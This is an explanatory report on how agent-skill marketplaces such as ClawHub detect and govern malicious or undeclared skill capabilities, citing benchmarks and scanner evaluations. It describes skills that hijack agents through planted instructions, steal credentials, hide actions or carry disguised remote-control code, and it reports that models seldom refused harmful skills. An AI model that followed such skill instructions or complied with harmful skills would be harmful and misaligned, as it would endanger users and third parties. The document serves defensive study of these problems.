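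The researchers then tested whether agents would refuse to help. They assembled 200 harmful skills, writing 62 themselves for categories that were rare in the catalogues, and tested them with six language models. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harm. The average was 0.27 when the models received a harmful request without the skill and 0.47 when the same request came with it. It rose to 0.76 when the request didn't state the harmful purpose. The models only wrote plans, and newer ones may refuse more often, but an operator shouldn't count on the agent to refuse a harmful skill that the marketplace let through.

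In the high-risk categories, the models almost never refused, and only about 16% of replies recommended review by a qualified person. When the request told the models to recommend it, at least 94% of replies did. An operator could therefore require skills in these categories to include that instruction. But the study tested the instruction only in the user's request, so it may not work as well inside a skill.

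Some uses are harmful only without permission. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), another benchmark, distinguishes between skills that hide harm unrelated to their stated task and skills whose risk depends on authorisation. A reviewer may find hidden harm in the files, but can't tell from them whether a future user will have permission to test somebody's network.

### An honest listing that ClawHub refused

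ClawHub blocked a skill even though its publisher had been open about its purpose. According to Koc and colleagues, the skill let an agent operate a web browser, and the publisher promoted it as a way to get past the checks websites use to keep out automated visitors. The skill did not necessarily endanger the person installing it. Koc and colleagues compare it with "potentially unwanted" applications, which Microsoft distinguishes from malware but still treats as a security concern.

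ClawHub's rules supported the refusal. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* excluded skills built to evade defences or abuse platforms, and gave more weight to complete abuse workflows than to isolated keywords. Under the current rules, a topic can be acceptable in a defensive or consent-based setting but unacceptable when a publisher packages it for abuse, so a browser tool for testing one's own website could pass.

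The refused skill received the verdict "malicious", which ClawHub also uses for software that steals from its users. That misdescribes a publisher who told the truth, and it leads users to fear an attack on themselves when the operator objected to the harm users could do to others. A separate verdict, such as "prohibited use", would have been more accurate.

### Bans and narrower versions

Operators can respond to a declared dangerous capability by banning it, asking for a narrower version, reviewing the build more closely, restricting it to verified users, attaching a warning, or requiring confirmation before each use.

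Money transfers are the clearest example of a ban. Anthropic excludes software that transfers money or other financial assets, or executes financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic has given written permission. OpenAI bars plugins from transferring money or cryptocurrency, or executing investment trades. The reviewer only has to establish whether the submitted software can do these things, not judge how good its safeguards are.

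ClawHub is less strict and prohibits spending tools only when they lack "clear human approval". A publisher could list a payment assistant that gets this approval there, but would need Anthropic's written permission to list it in Claude's directory and could not list it in ChatGPT's. Operators may also ban software they don't consider dangerous. For example, both Anthropic and OpenAI exclude software that serves advertisements.

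A narrower version of an agent can keep its useful capabilities and leave out the dangerous one. OpenAI, for example, allows plugins to help users shop for physical goods but normally requires users to complete the purchase on the seller's own website.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of narrowing for skills. It treated an action as excessive if the user's request did not authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. One skill for tracking focused work was meant to chart records on the user's computer, but it also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect details of the computer and the user's past commands.

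Their software confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, nearly 10%. It could then rewrite a skill so that these actions ran only when a task called for them. In the researchers' tests, the rewriting cut excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task.

A marketplace can't do all the narrowing in advance, because the same action may be necessary for one request and excessive for the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore assigns some of the work to agent developers, who should limit permissions to the current task, and some to the organisations that deploy agents, which should decide when an agent needs fresh authorisation. For a connector, the marketplace also depends on the publisher to change the code on the publisher's own server. Some builds can't be narrowed much. For example, a tool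 for removing duplicate records has to be able to delete records.

### Extra review and verified users

Extra review works best when the operator can limit it to a small group of builds. Pandey and colleagues suggest starting with the dangerous combinations, and say the groups of skills that had them, 397 and 628, were small enough to read by hand. That was true of their sample, but if the larger group made up the same share of the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues took from ClawHub in May, reviewers would have about 6,700 to read.

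Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, a severe finding can lead ClawHub to hide a publisher's existing content or to keep new releases hidden until staff review them. ClawHub lifts the hold if the finding is a false alarm. For the most sensitive categories, such as weapons and professional decisions, Jiang and colleagues recommend that experts review each skill before listing and that the marketplace verify the publisher's identity.

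Verifying users suits tools whose main danger is to third parties. For example, a marketplace could offer a network-testing skill only to security firms that have identified themselves. OpenAI similarly plans to support adult content once it has age verification and controls. Until then, every plugin in its directory must be suitable for users aged 13 to 17.

Verification establishes who a user is, but not what they will do with the tool. It is also easier to enforce for connectors and hosted agents, whose publishers can refuse requests from unverified accounts, than for skills, whose files a verified user can copy to anyone.

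### Warning labels and confirmations

A warning label leaves the decision to the user. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that ClawHub labels power and concern separately. The risk level, from low to high, shows how much power a skill has. The audit status, which can be pass, review, warn or malicious, indicates how the user should react. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account might have a medium risk level and the status "review", even if nothing is wrong with it. ClawHub accepts powerful behaviour if it is expected, disclosed and proportionate to the skill's purpose.

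ClawHub doesn't fully separate powerful skills from malicious ones, because it also gives a high risk level to releases with severe findings or signs of malice. A user who sees "high" has to read the findings to tell whether the skill is powerful or malicious.

Labels can also help agents choose tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that agents chose needlessly powerful tools less often when they could see each tool's privilege level. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. The improvement was more consistent when agents were also instructed to use the least privilege necessary. The study recommends using labels alongside outside enforcement, not in place of it.

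A label does little to protect third parties, because someone looking for a tool to harass people won't be put off by a notice that it can be used for harassment. On ClawHub, Jiang and colleagues found a median of 261 downloads for harmful skills and 229 for harmless ones.

Asking users to confirm each use puts the check closer to the moment of harm, but people soon approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests in the company's coding agent. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

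Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most confirmations with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) similarly argues that users who must approve every extension of narrow permissions are likely to grant broad ones so that they can get on with their work.

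However, when Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. A marketplace that relies on confirmation should therefore reserve it for rare and serious actions, such as payments, and show the user the amount and the recipient.

### Choosing between a ban and conditions

A ban is simple to enforce, but it weakens publishers' reason to declare a dangerous capability. A publisher who declares that a careful payment assistant can make payments gets the same refusal as one whose hidden payment function the reviewer discovers. Users who want the assistant may also get it from somewhere with no review.

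Conditional listing rewards honest publishers for disclosing and keeps both useful and risky builds available, but every condition sometimes fails. For example, a reviewer may miss a problem, or a tired user may approve the wrong payment.

Banning every build with high exposure would remove many that people want. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, the share of skills carrying risk rose with popularity on both marketplaces. On ClawHub, it rose from 62.4% in the least downloaded group to 69.6% in the most downloaded. The researchers attribute this to widely adopted skills doing more.

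Bans make most sense for agents built mainly to harm third parties, because the victims never see the label or get a chance to refuse confirmation. If a capability serves an ordinary task, the operator should first ask for a narrower version, then add review or confirmation for any remaining danger. Money transfers are a harder case, since the user can consent to the risk but may not be able to reverse a mistake. Anthropic's ban with written exceptions is a reasonable compromise, though it would help honest publishers more if the policy specified what they must show to get an exception.

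## Comparing the declaration with the code and instructions

An operator can respond only to dangerous capabilities it knows about. If the publisher leaves one out of the declaration, the reviewer has to find it by comparing the declaration with the build. For skills and plugins, most of the evidence is in the package, and several research teams have written software to make the comparison.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a general method in which software lists what a skill declares and what it can actually do, then reports every difference. Wu, Li and Liu work at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

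### How the two lists are made

The software first separates a skill into metadata (its description and declared fields), code and instructions. It sorts each passage by what the passage does, not by which file contains it. One skill was presented as a messaging integration, but its metadata contained a command for the agent to use it for every question the user asked. The software treats such a command as an instruction, even though it is in the file's header.

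Both lists use the same vocabulary of 29 capabilities, so that software can compare a sentence in a description with a line of code:

| Category | Capabilities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 | Sending a web request, accepting a connection |
| Files | 7 | Reading project files, reading sensitive files, deleting |
| Running programs | 4 | Starting another program, running text as code |
| Environment | 3 | Reading one setting, reading all settings |
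| Encoding | 3 | Compressing or encrypting data |
| Credentials | 3 | Reading, creating or sending a credential |
| Instructions to the agent | 5 | Overriding other instructions, hiding an action |

The list of declared capabilities, D, comes from the metadata. A conventional program reads the structured fields, a language model reads the prose, and the software combines their results. The list of actual capabilities, A, comes from the code and instructions. Programs that analyse code look for operations such as opening a file or contacting a server, and a language model reads the instructions.

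Language models sometimes report capabilities that aren't in the skill. The software therefore requires the model to quote a passage from the skill for each capability, and drops the capability if the quotation doesn't appear there. This check removed 5.7% of the models' claims.

The software then subtracts each list from the other. A − D contains the undeclared capabilities, which the skill has but the publisher didn't mention. D − A contains the unused ones, which the publisher declared but the software couldn't find in the skill. The software also records some routes that data can take through the code, such as from a credential to the network.

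### A calendar assistant

Suppose a publisher submits a calendar assistant and declares that it uses the network, reads the calendar and writes files. The code uses the network, reads the calendar and reads stored credentials.

| Capability | In D | In A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the network | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Reading the calendar | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Reading stored credentials | No | Yes | Undeclared: A − D |
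| Writing files | Yes | No | Unused: D − A |

The reviewer should first find out which credentials the assistant reads, why it needs them and where it sends them. Many calendar services require an access key, and the publisher may have thought that "reads the calendar" covered it. In that case, the publisher should name the key and the service that receives it in the declaration. If the code reads every password stored on the computer, calendar access doesn't explain it, and the reviewer should reject the build unless the publisher removes the access.

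The unused capability is less urgent. The publisher may have copied the declaration from a template, or planned an export function and never written it. The reviewer should ask whether the assistant needs to write files, and have the publisher delete the entry if it doesn't. Otherwise users will approve a capability the assistant doesn't need, and a later version could start using it without changing the declaration.

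The real vocabulary, unlike the one in this simplified example, has no entry for calendars, so the software would probably record both reading and deleting events as web requests. An assistant whose declaration covered only reading events could therefore pass the comparison even if it also deleted them, and a reviewer would still need to check the tools one by one.

### What the comparison found on ClawHub

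Wu and colleagues applied the method to 49,943 ClawHub skills that they collected in early 2026. They found 250,706 mismatches and used software to group similar ones into a taxonomy. By their main count, 80.0% of skills had at least one mismatch in the taxonomy. The share rises to 91.0% if they include mismatches that didn't fit any group and count skills with the same name separately.

About 46% of the mismatches were capabilities that the publisher had declared but that went unused, so these figures don't mean that four in five publishers hid something. Among the undeclared capabilities that the software could group, about three-fifths involved files, running programs or credentials, and ClawHub's metadata has no field for changed files.

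*Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The study covered 4,556 skills that contained code, taken from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community catalogues. Two of the researchers independently reviewed every skill and judged that 9.4% had security-relevant behaviour that the description did not cover. In another 24.3%, the description was merely less detailed than the code. For example, it might say that the skill writes a report but not which folder it writes to.

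The two teams disagree mainly because they define the declaration differently. He and colleagues include everything in the skill's main file, even the instructions, while Wu and colleagues count the instructions as behaviour. If the instructions openly tell the agent to read an access key and the metadata doesn't mention it, only Wu and colleagues report a mismatch. He and colleagues also ignore unused capabilities.

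Wu and colleagues' definition suits users who decide from the listing page, because they may never open the main file. The definition used by He and colleagues is better for judging concealment, since a publisher who writes something in the main file has hardly hidden it. Their 9.4% figure is approximate because each reviewer checked roughly 500 skills a day for about nine working days, which left little time for each skill.

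*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* makes a similar comparison for connectors whose code was available, and reports mismatches in 9.93% of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. The software asked a language model whether the description matched the code, then asked whether it did not, because the wording of a question can sway the answer. If the two answers conflicted, the model resolved the conflict in a further step. In most mismatches, the description misstated what the tool did, especially by claiming functions that the code lacked. A marketplace could repeat this check only if connector publishers provided their code.

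### Oversight or intent

Wu and colleagues also classified 163,754 of the mismatches by cause and attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Documentation errors alone made up 38.2%. Other innocent causes included leftovers from templates, ordinary helper functions and usage tracking.

Fifteen fixed rules assigned 45.9% of the grouped mismatches to a cause, and a language model classified the rest. The oversight figure includes 8,004 mismatches that the classifier labeled ambiguous. Excluding them changes the split only slightly, to 80.1% and 19.9%.

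The larger problem is that nobody checked the intent labels against independent evidence, such as the publishers' explanations. Some of the results also follow directly from the rules. Under one rule, any mismatch involving instructions to the agent counts as hijacking, so it isn't surprising that the classifier labeled 96% of undeclared capabilities in that category adversarial.

Another rule classifies a mismatch as credential theft if it combines credential access with outgoing network traffic. The calendar assistant has both, even if it only sends the user's calendar key to the calendar service. The software can't distinguish this from theft, because it records that data leaves the computer but not where it goes.

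Software by He and colleagues correctly identified 413 skills with undeclared behaviour, and 212 of them used a credential and sent it to an outside service without saying so. Sometimes the description named the service but not the credential. Wu and colleagues classed 56% of undeclared credential capabilities as adversarial, which may well be too high. They may also have missed some adversarial capabilities, because a careful thief can leave the same gaps in a declaration that a programmer leaves by mistake.

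Wu and colleagues predicted from the labels that 8.8% of the skills were malicious. They describe the flagged skills as candidates for review, not confirmed attacks. Pandey and colleagues judged 3.3% of a different sample to be malicious.

The capability lists have better support than the intent labels, but they also contain errors. Two people examined the evidence for 150 mismatches. In the 122 cases where both reached a decision, the evidence supported the claimed capability between 87.7% and 97.5% of the time, depending on how one counts their disagreements. Two language models that had played no part in the original analysis upheld a smaller share of the capability claims, averaging 61.1% in a sample of 69 skills. The researchers also estimated that the software had found only about 65–70% of the capabilities it should have.

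Some of these gaps come from the code analysis. In JavaScript and shell scripts, the software can miss data that passes from one file to another. It also never runs the skill, so it can't detect behaviour that appears only during use. *Cross-Layer Misalignment Detection in Agent Skills* (2026), which trains a model to check metadata against the rest of a skill, has a similar limit.

### Using mismatches to find malicious skills

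Wu and colleagues tested whether their evidence could help identify malicious skills. They assembled 906 skills, 404 of them malicious. A language model read each skill together with the evidence about its capabilities, and a fixed rule could override the model if the evidence indicated high risk.

The system correctly flagged 375 malicious skills, missed 29 and wrongly flagged 11 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged skills that were malicious, was 375 out of 386, or 97.2%. Its recall, the share of malicious skills that it flagged, was 375 out of 404, or 92.8%. The F1 score combines the two:

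F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.949

A perfect system has an F1 of 1. F1 is useful because a system can't score high by doing well on only precision or only recall. A system that flagged all 906 skills would have perfect recall, but its precision would be only 45% and its F1 about 0.62.

The score of 0.949 depends heavily on artificial examples. The researchers generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills using methods from two published benchmarks. The system caught 28 of the 44 malicious skills from real catalogues and raised 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.68. The real sample is small because most of the original skills were no longer online.

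Comparing declared and actual capabilities did help, however. When the same language model read the skills without the extra evidence, it caught only 14 of the 44 real malicious skills, and its F1 on the full set was 0.812. In one case, a skill for editing presentations declared only file access but contained disguised code that gave an outsider control of the computer. The language model judged the skill safe even with the evidence, but the fixed rule overruled it because the skill had undeclared capabilities that the researchers considered high-risk.

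### Matching behaviour in both directions

A skill can use a declared capability for something the publisher never described. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that promised to synchronise email but forwarded the user's local email files to an outside address. A comparison that recorded only "reads files" and "uses the network" might miss this.

The SkillConsist software compares whole behaviours. A language model breaks the skill into short records, each stating the condition under which something happens, what it affects and the result. Some records describe what the publisher promises, and others what the skill does. The software links related records, so that one promise can match several steps of code. It then checks whether every promise is implemented, and whether every implemented behaviour with an effect outside the skill is covered by a promise.

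This search can produce three kinds of finding:

- **Conflict:** the skill does something different from what the publisher declared, such as exporting one file format by default when the declaration names another.
- **Unimplemented:** the publisher promised a behaviour that the skill lacks.
- **Undeclared:** the skill has a behaviour that the declaration doesn't cover.

SkillConsist records the result as unknown if the evidence is incomplete. It reports a missing counterpart only after it has searched everything relevant. Without that requirement, false findings rose from 278 to 5,039.

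Meng and colleagues tested SkillConsist on ClawHub's 500 most downloaded skills and 133 from a benchmark of attacks on skills. Human reviewers found inconsistencies in 259 of the 500 popular skills, so popularity doesn't guarantee an accurate declaration. SkillConsist scored an F1 of 0.879 for deciding whether a skill had any inconsistency, but only 0.625 for identifying the specific inconsistency and its location. A reviewer needs those details to tell a publisher what to correct.

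These scores are also weak evidence of how well SkillConsist finds hidden capabilities, because only 41 of the 442 inconsistencies that the reviewers identified were undeclared behaviours. The rest were 218 unimplemented promises and 183 conflicts. The researchers didn't compare SkillConsist with behavioural integrity verification, because they couldn't find a public version of it. They did test an adapted version of He and colleagues' software, which found fewer than 1% of the inconsistent ClawHub skills. But that software detects only undeclared behaviour that affects security, so it would be expected to miss most inconsistent skills.

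### Proofs that a skill stays within its declaration

The methods described so far search for mismatches but can miss some. A few researchers want to prove that there are none, at least among the operations their software covers.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each skill an access level for each resource, such as files or the network. The levels run from none through read and write to full control. The software finds the highest level the skill's operations need and compares it with the declared level. Bhardwaj proves that if the needed level never exceeds the declared one, none of the skill's operations can go beyond the declaration.

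The proof covers only the operations that the software extracts from the package, including commands, web addresses and blocks of code. It does not cover commands that a skill assembles while running. Bhardwaj also designed a sandbox that would enforce the declaration during use, but has not built it.

In a test on 540 artificial skills, Bhardwaj's software caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.96. A search for known suspicious patterns accounted for all 250 detections, so the score supports the pattern search, not the proof. Bhardwaj states that the guarantee concerns declared capabilities and does not rule out malware.

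In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) also considers what the agent might do after reading a skill. The proposal has three parts. An analysis of the skill's scripts establishes every effect they could have. The software that runs the agent then refuses any tool call outside the declaration. Finally, a program checks possible sequences of calls for changes that would not appear in the activity log. The publisher supplies the results with the skill, but the user's software repeats the checks, so it doesn't have to trust the publisher's results.

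Metere gives the example of a skill that summarises web pages. Its declaration covered fetching pages from one site and reading saved copies. The analysis found that the script also wrote those copies to the computer, so the person responsible had to declare that capability or change the script. The undeclared capability was harmless, but the example shows how a declaration can fall behind the code.

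Metere has published working code that passes 53 tests of its parts, but these tests don't show that the guarantee holds for ordinary marketplace skills. The proof assumes that the script analysis never misses an effect, whereas the standard version of the software looks for text patterns, which can miss effects. Software by He and colleagues also relied on patterns, and 14 of the 15 cases it missed involved operations that the patterns didn't recognise.

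The check on sequences has a similar gap. The standard version tries every possible sequence, which Metere considers practical for up to about ten capabilities and eight calls. The proposal needs to cover all the calls that can occur before the agent's software checks its log, typically about 100. More powerful analysis programs could replace the standard parts, but they would make the system more complicated. Even then, the proof would hold only if the software running the agent works correctly, and it wouldn't stop the agent from revealing private information in an ordinary message.

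A publisher could also pass any of these proofs by declaring every capability. A − D would then be empty, but users would learn nothing about what the skill does. A marketplace that accepts proofs therefore still has to examine D − A and ask why the skill needs each declared capability.

### What a mismatch proves about concealment

On 5 March 2026, ClawHub's automated review rated Skill Build Helper, a skill that helps people write other skills, "suspicious" with medium confidence because of a typical mismatch. According to ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), the instructions allowed the agent to read environment variables and two settings files, where it might find passwords, but the publisher had declared none of this. The skill contained no code, so comparing the declaration with code alone would have missed the mismatch.

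The language model that wrote the review judged that the skill plausibly matched its description. The instructions mentioned the settings as a way to avoid writing secrets directly into a skill, which is a sensible precaution. The review advised users to ask the author either to declare the settings or to remove the instruction. A version with either change that also documented the commands it would run would have raised fewer concerns.

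The mismatch proved that the declaration was incomplete, but not that the skill had ever read a password or that the publisher meant to hide anything. Hiding something requires knowing about it, and comparing two lists gives no direct evidence of what the publisher knew. An operator can still hold back a listing until the publisher corrects the declaration, because users need accurate information whatever the reason for the error.

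To show concealment, a reviewer needs further evidence, such as disguised code, an instruction to keep an action from the user, or a capability unrelated to the skill's purpose. The presentation skill had disguised code, and editing slides doesn't require giving an outsider control of the computer. ClawHub's review reported nothing comparable in Skill Build Helper.

A declaration that matches the code and instructions doesn't prove that the publisher was honest. The publisher may have described a capability too broadly, the checking software may have missed one, or a remote service may do something the package doesn't reveal.

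If the reviewer finds a mismatch but no signs of an attack, they should hold the listing and ask the publisher a specific question, such as why the calendar assistant reads stored credentials. A publisher who made a mistake can usually answer and correct the declaration quickly. A publisher who was hiding the capability has to disclose it, remove it or lie about it. A false answer to a direct question would be much stronger evidence of concealment than the original omission.

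## Scanning code and instructions, and the problem of false alarms

A reviewer can question a publisher about stored credentials only after something has flagged the build. ClawHub had more than 67,000 skills at the end of May 2026, too many for people to read, so scanners pick out the ones that need attention. A scanner can miss a malicious skill or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Malicious skills are rare, so even an accurate scanner can raise many more false alarms than correct ones.

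### What ClawHub's scanners examine

In May 2026, ClawHub used three kinds of scanner, which Koc and colleagues describe in their study of the catalogue.

Static analysis searches a skill's files for suspicious patterns, such as a command that deletes files, a password written into the code, or software installed from an untrusted source. It is fast and consistent, but a pattern shows little about the code's purpose. A backup tool and a tool that steals data may both read a folder and send its contents to a server. Fixed rules are also bad at detecting harmful requests written in ordinary prose. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on one set of such skills. A Cisco scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious ones with static rules alone and 96.8% with the help of a language model.

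A malware reputation service checks whether a file is already known to be harmful. VirusTotal passes files to about 70 antivirus programs and to services that track dangerous web addresses. According to OpenClaw's announcement of its partnership with VirusTotal, ClawHub packs each skill into an archive and computes a hash, a fingerprint that changes if the contents change. If VirusTotal has already analysed an archive with that hash, ClawHub gets the result immediately. Otherwise it uploads the archive for analysis. Reputation checks work well against malware that criminals reuse, but they can't show whether a new skill requests too much access.

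SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, uses fixed rules and a language model to examine a skill's instructions, declared capabilities and metadata. It looks for problems such as excessive permissions, manipulation of the agent, and differences between declared and actual capabilities, and reports them as advisories, each with a severity. An advisory often means that a skill could do a lot of damage, not that its publisher intends harm. ClawHub does not block a skill on an advisory alone.

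### How ClawScan reaches a verdict

ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system, gives a language model the scanners' reports and the skill's metadata, origin and any moderation history. The model returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts that Koc and colleagues studied.

According to OpenClaw, ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, summary, metadata, requested access and content fit what a user would reasonably expect. It does not tally the scanners' results, so it can clear a skill that SkillSpector flagged or flag one that no scanner did.

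ClawHub at first relied more directly on VirusTotal. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported in February that ClawHub automatically approved skills that VirusTotal's language model called benign, attached a warning to suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub also rescanned every active skill daily.

The pipeline has changed again since May. An older version of OpenClaw's documentation lists VirusTotal as supporting evidence, but the current version leaves it out. Both versions include A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that uses a language model to look for vulnerabilities in a skill. A.I.G supplies evidence to ClawScan and cannot block a skill by itself. ClawHub rejects skills that contain a type of compiled file A.I.G cannot yet inspect, which is safer than treating an unread file as clean.

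### How rarely the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues published the verdicts and scanner results for the latest versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. ClawScan judged 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
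| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the catalogue. In 81.9% of these cases, only one scanner flagged the skill, and all three flagged only 468 skills. For any pair of scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because SkillSpector flags so much more than the others. Of the skills flagged by only one scanner, 91% (26,527) were flagged by SkillSpector. VirusTotal flagged only 5,225 skills, so its overlap with SkillSpector could not have exceeded about 16% even if SkillSpector had flagged every one of them. VirusTotal and static analysis make a fairer comparison, since static analysis flagged a similar number (4,434), but the two had only 586 flagged skills in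 common.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on skills.sh. It used different scanners and had no authors from OpenClaw or NVIDIA. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402. Of those flagged skills, 72% had a flag from just one scanner, and 33 skills had flags from all five.

Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each scanner examines. VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that received a malicious verdict because antivirus programs recognise harmful files, while SkillSpector mostly flagged skills with broad powers or poor disclosure. They conclude that a marketplace needs several layers of scanning. Overlap would be low if each scanner caught different dangers, but also if most of the flags were false alarms. The counts alone don't show which explanation matters more.

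The verdicts can't settle it either, because they are automated judgments, not human ones. ClawScan's language model had seen the scanners' results before it decided, so the 72.8% in the table is not the share of malicious skills that VirusTotal can catch. SkillSpector also uses a language model, and the two models may make the same mistakes. All six authors have an interest in the results, since two work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the catalogue, and four work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They acknowledge that nobody should treat the verdicts as ground truth, and they suggest having people label the disputed cases in a later release.

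### How often scanners are wrong

To measure a scanner's errors, researchers need skills they already know to be malicious or harmless. Yang and colleagues assembled 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from existing collections, checked the labels of the real-world examples by hand, and ran six scanners on the full set. The results below include the three scanners that ClawHub was using when the paper was written, and skill-vetter, a set of review instructions for a coding agent that had the best overall score.

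| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, static rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| A.I.G with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

Changing the language model changed the results considerably. With Qwen3.6, a smaller model that anyone can download, SkillSpector flagged 7.0% of harmless skills but caught only 68.7% of malicious ones. An operator who replaces the model to save money should measure the error rates again.

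In a larger test, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that VirusTotal raised false alarms on only 4 of 4,000 harmless skills, but caught only 21.6% of 3,944 malicious ones. The researchers had generated most of the malicious skills to cover many kinds of attack. VirusTotal's catch rate was 66 percentage points higher on the 703 skills that real attackers had published.

Those 703 skills varied little, and two accounts had published 81% of them. By early February, VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from a single ClawHub user. Antivirus programs are good at recognising repeated attacks, so VirusTotal's high score on real skills may not last if attackers start to vary their work. The artificial skills probably overstate how varied attacks are now.

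Other tests show the same trade-off, though results for the same product vary. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a local version of the scanner caught only 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. The two tests used different skills, settings and flagging thresholds. *MaliciousSkillBench* found no method that combined a high catch rate with few false alarms. In *SkillGate* (2026), two scanners flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of 1,500 harmless skills, even at the settings that gave their best overall scores.

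A vendor's own figures can look much better. Snyk (2026) reported that its detectors for critical problems caught 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular legitimate ones. Snyk found those malicious skills by reviewing what its scanners had flagged, so the set could not include any that the scanners had missed entirely. In Guo and colleagues' test, Snyk's scanner caught 28.7% of malicious skills and flagged about 2% of harmless ones.

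Language-model scanners can also give the same skill different verdicts on different runs. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times with Qwen3.6. On the hardest collection of real skills, SkillSpector changed its verdict on 57% of skills and A.I.G on 64%. On the other collections, they changed between 11% and 42% of their verdicts. The overall scores barely moved because errors in one run replaced errors in another, but a publisher's harmless skill could still be flagged in one run and cleared in the next.

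### Why scanners flag harmless skills

Yang and colleagues read 2,790 of the findings that had led scanners to flag harmless skills. The largest group, 36%, involved access to credentials or to files and settings on the user's computer. Nearly half of that group described normal use of an online service. For example, a skill that makes phone calls for the user was flagged because it sent an access key to the company that had issued it.

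Another 12% of the findings concerned differences between a skill's declaration and its behaviour. In 43% of these, the difference was real but amounted to something like an exaggerated description or an unnecessarily broad permission. Some scanners also misclassified ordinary instructions to the agent. One flagged as an attempt to bypass the user's permission an instruction that only told the agent to start the next phase of a task without asking.

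Better scanner instructions can remove many of these errors. Yang and colleagues instructed skill-vetter to consider whether a sensitive action served the skill's purpose and to reassess threats before dismissing them. The second instruction addressed a common failure. In most cases where a language-model scanner passed a malicious skill, it had detected the harmful content but dismissed it or rated it too low.

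With GPT-5.4, the revised version flagged about 9 of 150 harmless skills in one test, down from 66, and missed about 6 of 150 malicious ones, down from 11. The overall score improved in eight of nine combinations of model and test but fell in the ninth, so operators can't assume that a better prompt will help every model.

### Why estimates of dangerous skills differ

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from less than 1% to more than a quarter. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from two catalogues. *ClawdPwned* identified 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556 on ClawHub. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills in its audit, about the same share of the skills it examined.

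| Study | What it counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | At least one vulnerability, whether malicious, careless or merely risky | 26.1% |
| Snyk | At least one critical issue, according to its scanners | 13.4% |
| Snyk | Malicious content confirmed by people | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Likely malicious skills | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | Skills that ClawScan judged malicious | 0.3% |

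Most of the difference comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate theft, insecure code and patterns that could enable harm, because their software can't reliably distinguish them. A skill counts as vulnerable even if it only has unpinned dependencies, meaning that it installs whatever version of another program is current. They found vulnerabilities in 67.4% of skills for security testing, many of which contain attack tools for legitimate reasons. They found high-severity patterns, which they say strongly suggest malice, in 5.2% of all skills studied.

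Errors in the software probably don't explain the high figure of 26.1%. On skills that people had labelled, the software's precision was 86.7% and its recall was 82.5%. If those rates hold for the full collection, false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out, and the corrected share is about 27% (26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825).

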